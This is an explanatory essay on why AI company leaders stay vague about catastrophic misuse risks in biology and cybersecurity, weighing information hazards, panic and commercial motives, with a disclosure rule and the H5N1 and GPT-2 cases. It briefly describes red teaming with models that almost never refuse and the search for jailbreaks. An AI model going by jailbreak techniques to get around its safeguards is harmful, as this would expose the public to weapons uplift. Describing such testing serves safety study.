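# Why AI company leaders stay vague about AI dangers: fear of guiding attackers, fear of causing panic, and how to test both reasons

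## What do AI company leaders leave vague, and what reasons do they give?

Leaders of the largest AI companies publicly warn that their own products could help someone start an epidemic or break into military and industrial computer systems. They tend to speak in general terms, making clear that the danger is grave but often not saying how an attack would work, what the company saw in its tests, or how likely they think an attack is. They say they hold back because details could teach attackers and alarming language could make the public react badly. Companies also have commercial and legal reasons to say little, and outsiders can't tell from the silence alone which reasons apply.

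AI company leaders have been vague about AI's dangers for a few years. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) reported that the statement was one sentence long. It did not explain how extinction might come about or why anyone should expect it.

### The companies and the dangers

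The five companies that matter most here are OpenAI, led by Altman; Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei; Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis; Microsoft AI, led by Mustafa Suleyman; and Meta, where Alexandr Wang is chief AI officer. In June 2026 all five men, although rivals, signed the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). This open letter asks legislators to make sellers of custom-made DNA check their orders and customers. The signatories saw "a real possibility" that AI would weaken the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach, but called the evidence about present-day danger "genuinely mixed". *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) notes that some DNA manufacturers signed too, so the request was not controversial.

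The same circle is blunter in private. A month later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column reported that its writers ask almost every AI leader which risk worries them most, and that almost all name a killer pathogen that spreads too fast to stop. The column added that leaders also say this publicly, but "in more careful ways".

"Catastrophic misuse" means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm on a very large scale. Harm that a system does of its own accord is a separate worry, mostly outside the scope here. Companies differ on how large the harm must be. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for dangerous capabilities, "severe harm" starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for existential threats or the destabilization of global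 systems, and takes COVID-19 as the yardstick for newly invented biological weapons. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses "severe risks" and is built around Critical Capability Levels, which the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes as the points where a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. Meta and Microsoft also have policies, which are among the twelve compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. So a leader who says "catastrophic" without giving a number could mean thousands of deaths or the end of civilization.

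In biology, the companies worry about amateurs making known threats and experts developing new ones. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, and Anthropic's corresponding threshold mentions an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI's higher rating, "Critical", covers a model that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel agent, or that can do all the engineering work on a threat without human involvement.

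In cybersecurity, OpenAI's High level means a model removes bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for instance by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model could find and exploit "zero-days", flaws the software's maker does not yet know about, in many hardened real-world systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it could devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

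In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks the danger of biological attacks well above that of cyberattacks. He argues that cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and that defenders have some hope of keeping pace with them. But AI-led cyberattacks have already happened at scale, while the biological attack he fears has not.

### Uplift, red teaming and risk reports

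Three terms come up whenever companies discuss these dangers.

Uplift is the extra ability an AI model gives someone to do harm, compared with what they could do without it. A model that recites a textbook gives little uplift to anyone who can borrow the book, but one that can tell a beginner why an experiment failed may give much more. Amodei likens this kind of help to technical support that talks a customer through a repair over weeks or months. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to look for the bottlenecks in an attack, because help there matters more than help anywhere else. Measured uplift also depends on the baseline, which for OpenAI's High biological threshold is the tools available in 2021.

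Amodei writes that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested its models might be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. This uplift figure is informative, and more than most leaders offer. But it is a ratio, so without the starting likelihood, readers can't tell whether the chance rose negligibly, from one in a million to two in a million, or seriously, from one in ten to two in ten.

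In red teaming, experts try to make a system do harmful things to learn whether it can. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release. For such tests, the company uses a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker might find a way around refusals. It treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since someone may later find a better way to bring out its abilities. Red teams also attack the safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its makers trained it not to do.

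A risk report is a company's published account of the dangers of its models and the evidence for its assessment. Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months. Each is supposed to cover how the models could cause a catastrophe, the test results, the safeguards, the risk that remains after them, and why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. OpenAI promises comparable information with its major releases. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that the reports increase transparency but points out that they still largely rely on self-reporting. Companies also redact the reports, removing passages before publication.

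### The attacker reason and the panic reason

The attacker reason rests on the idea of an information hazard, which is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. In Amodei's account of AI's dangers in biology, the public is protected because the skill to build a biological weapon and the desire to kill at random rarely occur in the same person. People with the skill usually have careers, discipline and a great deal to lose, so they rarely want to build one, and those who do want to kill at random rarely know how. An AI model could give them that knowledge, and so, on a smaller scale, could an executive who publicly explained how to make such a weapon. This is why Amodei declines to go into detail about making them in the essay.

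Fear of guiding attackers is a reason for vagueness only if the detail is correct, useful, and hard for an attacker to find elsewhere. The worry is about the rare listener who would act on the detail, even if a million others would do nothing with it.

The panic reason is that ordinary people might respond to a warning in harmful ways, even if it contains no technical facts. They might panic, meaning that they flee or protect themselves in other ways that are out of proportion to the danger and make things worse. Ordinary fear or anger does not count as panic. They might also become fatalistic, believing that a bad outcome cannot be prevented and that acting is pointless. A few might turn violent. Altman told Axios (2026) that he did not want to go "too doomer". "Doomer" is a common critical label for people who treat an AI catastrophe as inevitable, though speakers also apply it to much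 milder views.

A leader can hold either reason without the other, and they call for different behaviour. A leader who worries about guiding attackers can withhold a laboratory step from the public, share it with vetted scientists, and still say plainly how bad the danger is. One who worries about causing panic doesn't need to hide the step for that reason, but does need to choose words carefully, and perhaps take care in presenting their estimate of the odds.

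### Method, evidence and judgement

A speaker can be vague about three things: method (how an attack is done), evidence (what tests or real incidents showed) and judgement (how likely or severe they think the harm is).

Suppose that a company finds its new model can help untrained people shut down a city's water supply. Its chief executive might say any of the following (all invented):

- "Eight in ten novices shut down our replica plant with the model's help, and I expect a real attack within two years, but I won't describe how they did it."
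- "The model tricks an engineer into giving up a password and then stops the pumps, and I expect a real attack within two years, based on what we've seen internally."
- "The model tricks an engineer into giving up a password and then stops the pumps, and eight in ten novices managed it, which is something society will want to reflect on."

The first executive is vague about method, the second about evidence and the third about judgement. All three sound guarded, but they leave the public in different positions. A city council that heard the first would know it had to act soon. If it heard the second, it would have to take the company's word for it. If it heard the third, it would have good facts but wouldn't know whether the person who knows the model best is frightened.

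Real statements divide up in the same way. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published in August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. That is a fairly frank judgement tied to a public definition, but OpenAI gave no test scores with it and described no attacks, so readers learned almost nothing about evidence or method. A few weeks later, Altman told Axios that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". This is vaguer, because a reader cannot tell which harm he had in mind or how probable he thought it was.

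The two reasons cover these three kinds of vagueness very unevenly.

| What the speaker leaves vague | Could the attacker reason justify it? | Could the panic reason justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Yes, often: the missing steps are what an attacker needs | Rarely: few people panic over a technical procedure |
| Evidence | Sometimes: a detailed result can show which route works, a summary score usually cannot | Sometimes: a stark result can alarm people, though context may be a better remedy than silence |
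| Judgement | Hardly ever: an estimate of the odds teaches nobody how to do anything | This is its main target, together with tone |

Evidence is the difficult row because some of it would help attackers much more than the rest. Knowing that novices did better with the model than without it would help an attacker very little. A full log of the same experiment, with every question the novices asked and every answer that worked, would be close to a manual. Companies therefore have a good reason to withhold some evidence, but that reason weakens as the evidence gets more general.

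The judgement row has one small exception. A leader who says which kind of attack frightens experts most may give the idea to someone who had never considered it. That argument has little force for biological weapons, because leaders have already named the danger, including in an open letter to legislators. The argument is even weaker for probabilities, and fear of guiding attackers does not justify a leader's refusal to say how likely a disaster is.

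### Other interests that could explain silence

Restraint means withholding information that would cause harm if known, while evasion means withholding information that would embarrass the speaker, cost them money or commit them to something. Five ordinary business interests could lead to evasion. Every large company has these interests, so listing them is not an accusation against anyone.

Leaders may stay vague to protect sales, since customers may hesitate to buy a product whose maker describes in detail how it could kill people. But warnings can also help sales. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, called Amodei's essay as much a marketing message as a call to action, because Anthropic's reputation for safety helps it win business customers, though he did not think Amodei was insincere. A dramatic but unspecific warning may help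 sales most, because it advertises a powerful product without giving buyers a particular danger to worry about.

Protecting the share price is a similar reason to stay vague, because investors may sell on news of a specific danger but ignore a general one. Liability gives company lawyers a reason to cut specifics. If the company wrote that it knew its model could help with a certain attack, and that attack then happens, the victims' lawyers will quote the document.

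Vagueness has an especially direct link to regulation. Amodei argues that much stronger government action should wait for stronger evidence of concrete danger, and for "enough specificity about the danger to formulate rules". He favours transparency laws, and thinks the time for targeted rules on biological weapons may be near. But if rules depend on specifics, a company that wanted to avoid rules would have a motive to withhold them. Existing law also puts pressure on wording. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company's practices line up with new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

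A company's own promises can have the same effect as regulation. Under the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. A hedged judgement of the danger therefore leaves the company more room to continue than a definite one, which can be expensive. Safeguards at lower levels also cost money. Amodei estimates that the filters Anthropic uses to block answers related to biological weapons account for close to 5 percent of the total cost of running some models.

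The last interest is competition. Rivals can learn from detailed test results how good a model is and sometimes how its makers trained it. Both companies say openly that they protect such information. OpenAI may redact its published results "to protect intellectual property or safety", which combines two very different purposes. Anthropic lists its grounds for redacting a risk report separately, as legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. It promises to disclose each redaction and aims to give a brief reason, but warns that in many cases the reason will be very general. Readers cannot always tell whether a company removed a passage because it was dangerous or because it contained a trade secret.

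## When does publishing a detail help attackers more than defenders?

Publishing a dangerous detail does more harm than good when attackers would struggle to find it themselves and defenders can do little with it. Withholding it is more dangerous when attackers will probably find it anyway and defenders could use it to protect people. Biologists and computer security researchers have argued for decades about when to publish such details, and AI companies borrow from both fields.

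### Four kinds of information hazard

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), catalogued the ways in which true information can do harm. Four of his types matter most for what AI leaders say. Imagine parents who keep the biscuits in a kitchen cupboard with a keypad lock:

- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the code for the lock.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, such as the remark that the buttons people press most get shiny. A clever child can do the rest.
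- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something people already know about. The children know all twelve cupboards, but parents who keep warning them off one have shown them where to look.
- A template hazard comes from an example that others copy. If the eldest child gets a biscuit every day by pestering Grandpa, the younger ones will pick up the method without anyone explaining it.

Bostrom's example of a data hazard is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Company leaders' public warnings contain no such data, but they can still pass on an idea or draw attention to one. Bostrom points out that someone who wants to do harm has a vast number of methods to choose from, so a speaker who singles out the most promising ones saves them a long search.

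This has happened before. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) write in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that Japan took Western powers' public renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva protocols as a sign that the weapons were useful, then developed and used its own. American worries about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme.

These cases are the best argument for care with even general warnings. The argument is weaker for engineered pandemics, because AI leaders have already named them in public. Bostrom thinks, though, that repeating a known idea can still raise its profile. Hiding a topic can also draw attention to it. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

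Bostrom lists these harms without trying to estimate how common or serious they are, or to weigh them against the benefits of openness, so his catalogue is not an argument for silence. It also covers much more than help to attackers, including the risk that a rival firm gets hold of a company's intellectual property and the risk of embarrassment. A company may therefore be correct to call a test result an information hazard even when withholding it protects only the company.

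### A rule for when to publish

A simple rule compares the danger that publication adds with the danger it removes. Publishing a detail is justified if

d > u(1 − k)

where u is how much the probability of an attack would rise if attackers learned the detail, k is the chance that they would learn it anyway, and d is how much the probability would fall because defenders act on it.

The right-hand side is the danger that publication adds. It is zero if attackers are certain to learn the detail anyway (k = 1), and it equals u if they have no other way to learn it (k = 0).

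Suppose someone has to decide whether to publish each of two details, a software flaw that already has a fix and a biological procedure that would help someone make a pathogen. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Detail | u | k | Danger added, u(1 − k) | Danger removed, d | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw with a fix available | 2% | 0.9 | 0.2% | 1% | Publish |
| Biological procedure | 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.08% | 0.01% | Withhold |

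The software flaw is very useful to attackers, but they would probably have found it anyway, so publishing it raises the chance of an attack by only 0.2 percentage points. Users who hear about the flaw install the fix, which lowers the chance by 1 point. Overall, publishing makes an attack 0.8 points less likely.

The biological procedure raises the probability of an attack by much less, because an attacker would need many other things. But few attackers would work it out alone, and defenders can't do much with it, so publishing makes an attack 0.07 percentage points more likely. If the attack would kill a million people, that increase amounts to 700 deaths on average. The rule omits the size of the harm because it is the same on both sides, but that size determines how bad a wrong decision would be.

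Neither decision depends on precise guesses. If the other numbers stayed the same, withholding the software flaw would make sense only if its k fell below 0.5, and publishing the procedure would make sense only if its k rose above 0.9.

People deciding whether to publish seldom have numbers for these quantities, but researchers have worked out what raises or lowers each one. For u, Lewis and colleagues compare an attack to a puzzle. A piece is less dangerous to reveal when more of the other pieces are missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most dangerous to reveal. That piece may be skill at a laboratory technique rather than an experimental result.

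Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, analyse the factor behind k, which they call "counterfactual possession". The attackers who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, so k depends on which attackers are being considered. Lewis and colleagues argue that hiding something easy to discover achieves little if the likely attackers are a few experts. If they are a crowd of amateurs, having to work out even an easy step may stop many of them. Amodei's fear about biology concerns amateurs, so "any expert knows this" is a poor argument for publishing a laboratory step.

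Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that researchers should not justify publishing something by saying that somebody else might soon publish it. If everyone reasoned that way, everything would be published. They suggest asking what decision you would want the whole field to make.

Defenders might also have found the detail anyway, so d should count only what publication adds. The size of d also depends on whether knowing about an attack helps anyone stop it. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge does not help anybody build a better bunker.

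Shevlane and Dafoe expected publishing AI research to be more like publishing a centrifuge design than disclosing an ordinary software flaw. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognize each other by voice, which a software patch can't fix. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. Their argument still works well for fraud and propaganda, but less well for the software flaws that AI models now find, because programmers can patch those.

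The rule counts only one benefit of publication, which is preventing attacks. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately set aside the others, including scientific progress and outsiders' ability to hold a laboratory to account. A detail that narrowly fails the test might still be worth publishing for those reasons. But Lewis and colleagues think uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. They add that it is very valuable to clarify how big a hazard is, which is a good argument for publishing summary test results.

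### Telling only the defenders

So far the choice has been between telling everyone and telling no one. A company can also use restricted sharing, which means giving sensitive details only to vetted people or bodies. Defenders it can tell privately will act whether or not it publishes, so the only defenders who count in favour of publishing are those it cannot reach privately.

Publishing the software flaw would do more harm than good on the day someone discovers it, before a fix exists. Attackers have had less time to find it, so k might be only 0.5 (again, an invented number), and publishing would add a full point of danger. The maintainer is the only defender who can do much, and the finder can reach the maintainer by private email. Publishing would also lead a few cautious users to stop using the program, but that might remove only 0.1 points. The finder should therefore tell only the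 maintainer. Once the fix is out, millions of people need to install it, and nobody can write to all of them in confidence. The table covers this later situation, in which publishing is the better choice.

This is the reasoning behind coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainer privately and publishes details only after a fix or a deadline. OpenAI's plan for handling flaws that AI finds is similar. It lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*.

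In biology, many of the most useful defenders are vaccine developers, public health agencies and companies that screen DNA orders. There are few enough of them for an AI company to contact privately, which strengthens the case for keeping a dangerous procedure from the public. It also means that a company that withholds a procedure for fear of guiding attackers has little excuse for not telling these defenders about it.

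Leaks can defeat restricted sharing. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, a 2023 paper on release methods, describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service. The model's weights, the numbers needed to run it independently, leaked 12 days later.

### Why software secrets expire

A programmer can often write a patch for a software flaw within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely and can spread automatically over the internet. Once people install it, details of the flaw are of little use for attacking them. Willis (2025), of Google's flaw-hunting team Project Zero, stresses that a flaw is fixed for users only when they install the update.

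Nobody can update the human body this way. Scientists have no vaccine for some viruses, including HIV, and even a good vaccine takes time to make and deliver. A recipe for a dangerous pathogen could therefore stay dangerous for decades. Lewis and colleagues note that it could even become more dangerous if the techniques it requires get cheaper.

Door locks are also hard to fix once a flaw is published. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Publishing such flaws was customary in his field, but locksmiths called him irresponsible, and Shevlane and Dafoe explain why the two trades disagreed. The only complete fix was to replace master-key systems in buildings all over the world.

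AI is making software flaws much harder to keep secret for long. Since 2021, Project Zero had given software makers 90 days to fix a flaw, plus 30 days for the fix to reach users. In November, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team was replacing this policy. AI makes it more likely that several people, some of them malicious, will find the same flaw, and attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. The extra 30 days can therefore mislead users into thinking a flaw is still secret. *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Project Zero will allow 60 days from February 2027 and 30 days from January 2028.

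Three days after Silvanovich's post, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, gives the same reason, that AI makes rediscovery more likely. In the rule, k is rising towards 1, so fear of guiding attackers is becoming a weaker reason to withhold software flaws.

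Even a hint can now be enough to find a software flaw. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public patch was available, when he knew only roughly what it was about. This is one person's experience, but if it is typical, hinting at a flaw in a particular program may be worse than either silence or full publication, because attackers can use the hint and ordinary users can't. A leader who says only that AI will find many flaws doesn't give attackers that kind of hint.

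### The case against secrecy

Many computer security researchers have long distrusted arguments for keeping flaws secret. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called publishing them "information anarchy" and said everyone would be safer if researchers kept the details to themselves. Schneier (2001), in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, saw this as Microsoft leading a campaign to restrict information about flaws.

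Secrecy works only if hackers can't find the flaws on their own and companies will spend money fixing flaws the public doesn't know about. Schneier says in *Debating Full Disclosure* that both assumptions are false. If he is right, withholding details protects users very little, because attackers can already find the flaws (k is already high), and it removes the pressure on companies to fix them. Users who don't know about a flaw also can't protect themselves by switching the program off. Vendors hate disclosure, Schneier (2011) writes in *Recent Developments in Full Disclosure*, because it brings bad press and forces them to pay for repairs.

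*"Faux" Disclosure* (2006), a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, argues that the threat of full disclosure is what makes vendors act. A threat can work without anyone carrying it out, so coordinated disclosure with a firm deadline keeps most of the pressure on the vendor and gives attackers much less help.

In software security, an outsider who finds a flaw can threaten to publish it if the vendor does nothing. An AI company faces no such threat when its own testers find that its model can help someone make a pathogen, so it can set its own deadline or none. The argument that negligent vendors need outside pressure therefore applies especially to AI companies, but it supports outside checks and deadlines more than publishing the dangerous procedure itself.

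Secrecy can hinder defenders in biology too. In 2013 researchers reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralize, and they kept its genetic sequence out of public databases. Lewis and colleagues point out that this severely limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. It also prolonged a false alarm, since other laboratories contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins only when they eventually received samples.

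Security researchers also use the term "faux disclosure" for announcing a danger without giving anyone the means to check it. Schneier (2006), in *Faux Disclosure*, pointed to an essay that applied the term to a conference talk in which two researchers showed a video of themselves taking over an Apple laptop. The audience learned that something was wrong, but the video was a poor substitute for evidence they could examine. A researcher who needs to keep details secret for a while can at least publish a hash commitment, a fingerprint of the document that can later be used to prove what it contained.

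### The H5N1 papers

In autumn 2011, a US government advisory panel reviewed two unpublished papers about H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans.

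The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) thought the world should learn that H5N1 could become a pandemic virus, but not how to make it one. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) recounts that in December all 23 members voted to recommend redacting the details and giving them only to researchers who needed them. The journal *Science* agreed, on condition that the government wrote a plan for sharing the details with responsible scientists who asked.

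In January 2012, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments. NIH (2012), the US medical research agency that had funded the work, welcomed the pause, which eventually lasted about a year. At the end of a World Health Organization meeting that February, 22 scientists and officials called for full publication.

The board then reversed itself. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously in March for publishing a revised version of Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after further changes. The researchers had supplied new information, and the majority no longer thought the papers would enable misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and airborne. The majority also thought knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for them in nature.

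The six dissenters found the same Fouchier manuscript "immediately and directly enabling" and doubted that surveillance systems could make much use of the mutations soon. The two sides disagreed about both u and d, and the board's published findings include no numerical estimate of either.

The reversal also had a practical reason. Board member Ken Berns told Holtcamp that redaction could not work because there was no good international way to pass the details to people who needed them, and no agency would take on the job. If the board could not reach defenders privately, the benefit to all of them counted in favour of publication. The reversal is poor evidence that publication is better than restricted sharing, because nobody managed to try restricted sharing. The board called for a secure way to share such details, and researchers have since used restricted sharing for some protein-design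 results.

The US government accepted the new advice, but the Dutch government used export-control law to delay Fouchier's paper, as CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* reported. Both papers came out in 2012. The US government then shifted its focus from publication to funding, so that reviewers could consider the danger before anyone did the experiment. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces this shift through a 2013 framework for H5N1, a funding pause in 2014 and broader policies in 2017 and 2024. None of these measures covered privately funded research.

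### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), whose authors included Dario Amodei, said the company would withhold the full model because people might use it for fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam. OpenAI released a much smaller version and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using computer security's term "responsible disclosure". It admitted that other researchers could reproduce its work, but hoped to gain time for discussion.

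EFF, a digital rights group, objected that the comparison with computer security made no sense because there was no vendor who could fix the problem and no date for full release. OpenAI had let a few journalists use the model but had given the public only a bullet-point list of risks, without a serious assessment to support it. One resulting headline was "Brace for the robot apocalypse."

Shevlane and Dafoe agreed with EFF that no quick fix existed, but the two sides drew opposite conclusions about publishing. EFF thought society had to adapt and needed the information to do so, and that waiting would only let powerful groups catch up in private. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that adapting would take a lot of time and resources, so publication would do less good than it does for software. EFF's complaint about the missing risk assessment is valid on either view, because an analysis of the dangers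 would have been far less useful to a spammer than the model.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, shared the biggest with selected partners, and published the full model in November. By then others had replicated it. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version, partly to show how easy it was. A student in Munich also built one but decided not to release it. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model.

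When it released the full model, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and that readers found the largest version's text only slightly more credible than the next largest's (6.91 versus 6.72 out of 10). These findings do not show whether the delay was worthwhile, since misuse may have been rare because the delay worked or because the model was never very dangerous. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not see what governments and skilled criminals were doing.

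OpenAI watched online forums where less skilled people might plan misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that some people there talked about misusing GPT-2, but that they showed little technical understanding and the talk had declined by mid-May. The researchers believed media attention after the February announcement had prompted the talk.

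## What have leaders disclosed and withheld about biological misuse?

AI company leaders say openly that they fear biological attacks, but they do not explain how to carry one out. The public evidence behind their warnings has grown since 2023, when Anthropic released almost none. Companies have since published test results, and outside researchers have run a trial in which novices spent eight weeks in a real laboratory. These results allow at least a rough check of a forecast that Amodei made in 2023.

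### Amodei's 2023 testimony

In July 2023 Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that AI could soon let many more people carry out a large biological attack. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts, studying whether a model could supply the hard steps in making a biological weapon, which can't be found on Google or in a textbook. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, reported that models could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a "substantial risk" that models would fill in all the steps within two to three years unless companies put safeguards in place.

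He told the senators that he was describing the findings "at a very coarse level of detail". He did not name the steps, and fear of guiding attackers easily justifies withholding that kind of method. But he also left out nearly all the evidence, including how many steps the experts had tested and how often the model got them right. He offered any senator a fuller private briefing. Anthropic had already briefed officials and research institutes, and he said that all of them found the results "disquieting". These private briefings let a few people outside the company question the findings, while everyone else learned only that some well-informed people were worried.

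Amodei was open about his forecast of what models without safeguards could do, but the condition about safeguards was not always included. In his spoken statement, which Hendrix (2023) published in *Transcript*, he repeated the forecast without it, though he went on to say that Anthropic had protected its own models. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, had already presented the forecast as one of when the danger would arrive, telling the room that several witnesses "put the timeline at two years" for some of the most severe biological dangers.

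The next day Anthropic published a companion post, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). Experts had spent more than 150 hours questioning a model without the usual monitoring. In most areas it rarely produced detailed, accurate, expert-level knowledge, but in some areas it did so often. Anthropic called the details "highly sensitive" and did not name the areas. This was sensible, because an attacker could use a list of a chatbot's most reliable topics to decide where to start.

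Anthropic also wrote that a model could speed up an attacker's work and make new tasks possible, and that both effects were "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". It expected real danger in two to three years rather than five or more, again if nobody added safeguards. It had built numerical tests but published no scores. It still wanted to run other experiments, including a comparison between a model and a search engine, which is the basic measurement of uplift. Anthropic may therefore have had no good uplift figure to withhold.

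That November, Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) reported that Anthropic had declined to comment further on the findings. Rocco Casagrande, whose firm Gryphon Scientific had done the red teaming, said the models were "a lot more capable than I thought they would be", but this too was an expert's judgement given without evidence.

### OpenAI's study and its 2025 warning

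OpenAI disclosed more in January 2024, when it reported a test of whether GPT-4 helps people make a biological threat. It gave some volunteers GPT-4 and others only the internet, then scored their answers to questions about the task. The volunteers were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was large enough to rule out chance. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 posed "at most" a slight risk, Semafor reported. OpenAI also published sample questions but removed sensitive details such as the names of pathogens.

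OpenAI's study is a useful precedent, although its results were good news, which companies find easier to publish. OpenAI had the same reasons as Anthropic to fear guiding attackers, yet it published its sample size, comparison group and results.

In June 2025, OpenAI warned that its coming models might provide "novice uplift" by helping people with little scientific training to make dangerous weapons. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk*, quotes Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, who expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the High level. This was a fairly precise judgement because OpenAI had published a definition of High. The warning included no new test results, though OpenAI had published several biological tests of o3 that April.

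Heidecke was also specific about the kind of threat, saying he was less worried about entirely new pathogens than about people "replicating things that experts already are very familiar with". This helps defenders, who can concentrate on vaccines, treatments and screening lists for known diseases, but gives attackers very little information. He was vaguer about OpenAI's protections. He said that 99 percent accuracy would not be enough and that the company needed "near perfection", but he gave no figure for how close it was.

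### What Amodei told readers in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei again withheld the method, "for reasons that should be obvious", but gave a more detailed judgement than in 2023. He thought models without safeguards were probably nearing the point where they could guide someone with a science or engineering degree, but no biology degree, through the whole process of making a weapon. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one became possible. Over a few years and across millions of users, though, he saw "a serious risk of a major attack", perhaps with millions of casualties, but he did not estimate its probability.

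The main evidence was his estimate that models might double or triple the likelihood of success in several areas. He did not state the baseline, which test produced the estimate, how many people took part, or what counted as success.

Amodei then answered four objections from sceptics, and readers can check some of his answers better than others.

- **The information is already on Google.** He replied that Google never had certain key steps or much of the practical know-how, and that by the end of 2023 models were going beyond it for some steps. To check this, a reader would need to know which steps he meant.
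- **Models only help with theory.** His answer was the company's own measurements from mid-2025, so readers have to trust Anthropic.
- **Society can block attacks in other ways, such as screening DNA orders.** He supports screening but pointed out that no federal rule required it. He cited an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. Here outsiders had done the work, and there was a number to examine.
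- **People who could use a model this way may not want to.** Amodei called this the best objection. A biological attack takes months of patience, may infect the attacker and is hard to aim at particular people. He thought these were flimsy protections, since motives change and some terrorists are very patient. Readers can weigh this argument without any secret data.

The MIT result might encourage an attacker by showing that most suppliers didn't stop the order. But legislators are unlikely to close a gap they don't know about, and the result gives them a reason to act. Amodei was willing to publicize a specific weakness when this supported a specific remedy.

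In a footnote, he wrote that transparency laws should not force companies to describe the weapon-making steps that their safeguards block, and that the laws already passed in California and New York allow for this. This narrow exception covers methods. It would not excuse a company from publishing how many people it tested or how much better they did. In another footnote, he wrote that an honest search for evidence must also be able to turn up "evidence of a lack of danger".

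### The DNA letter and private candour

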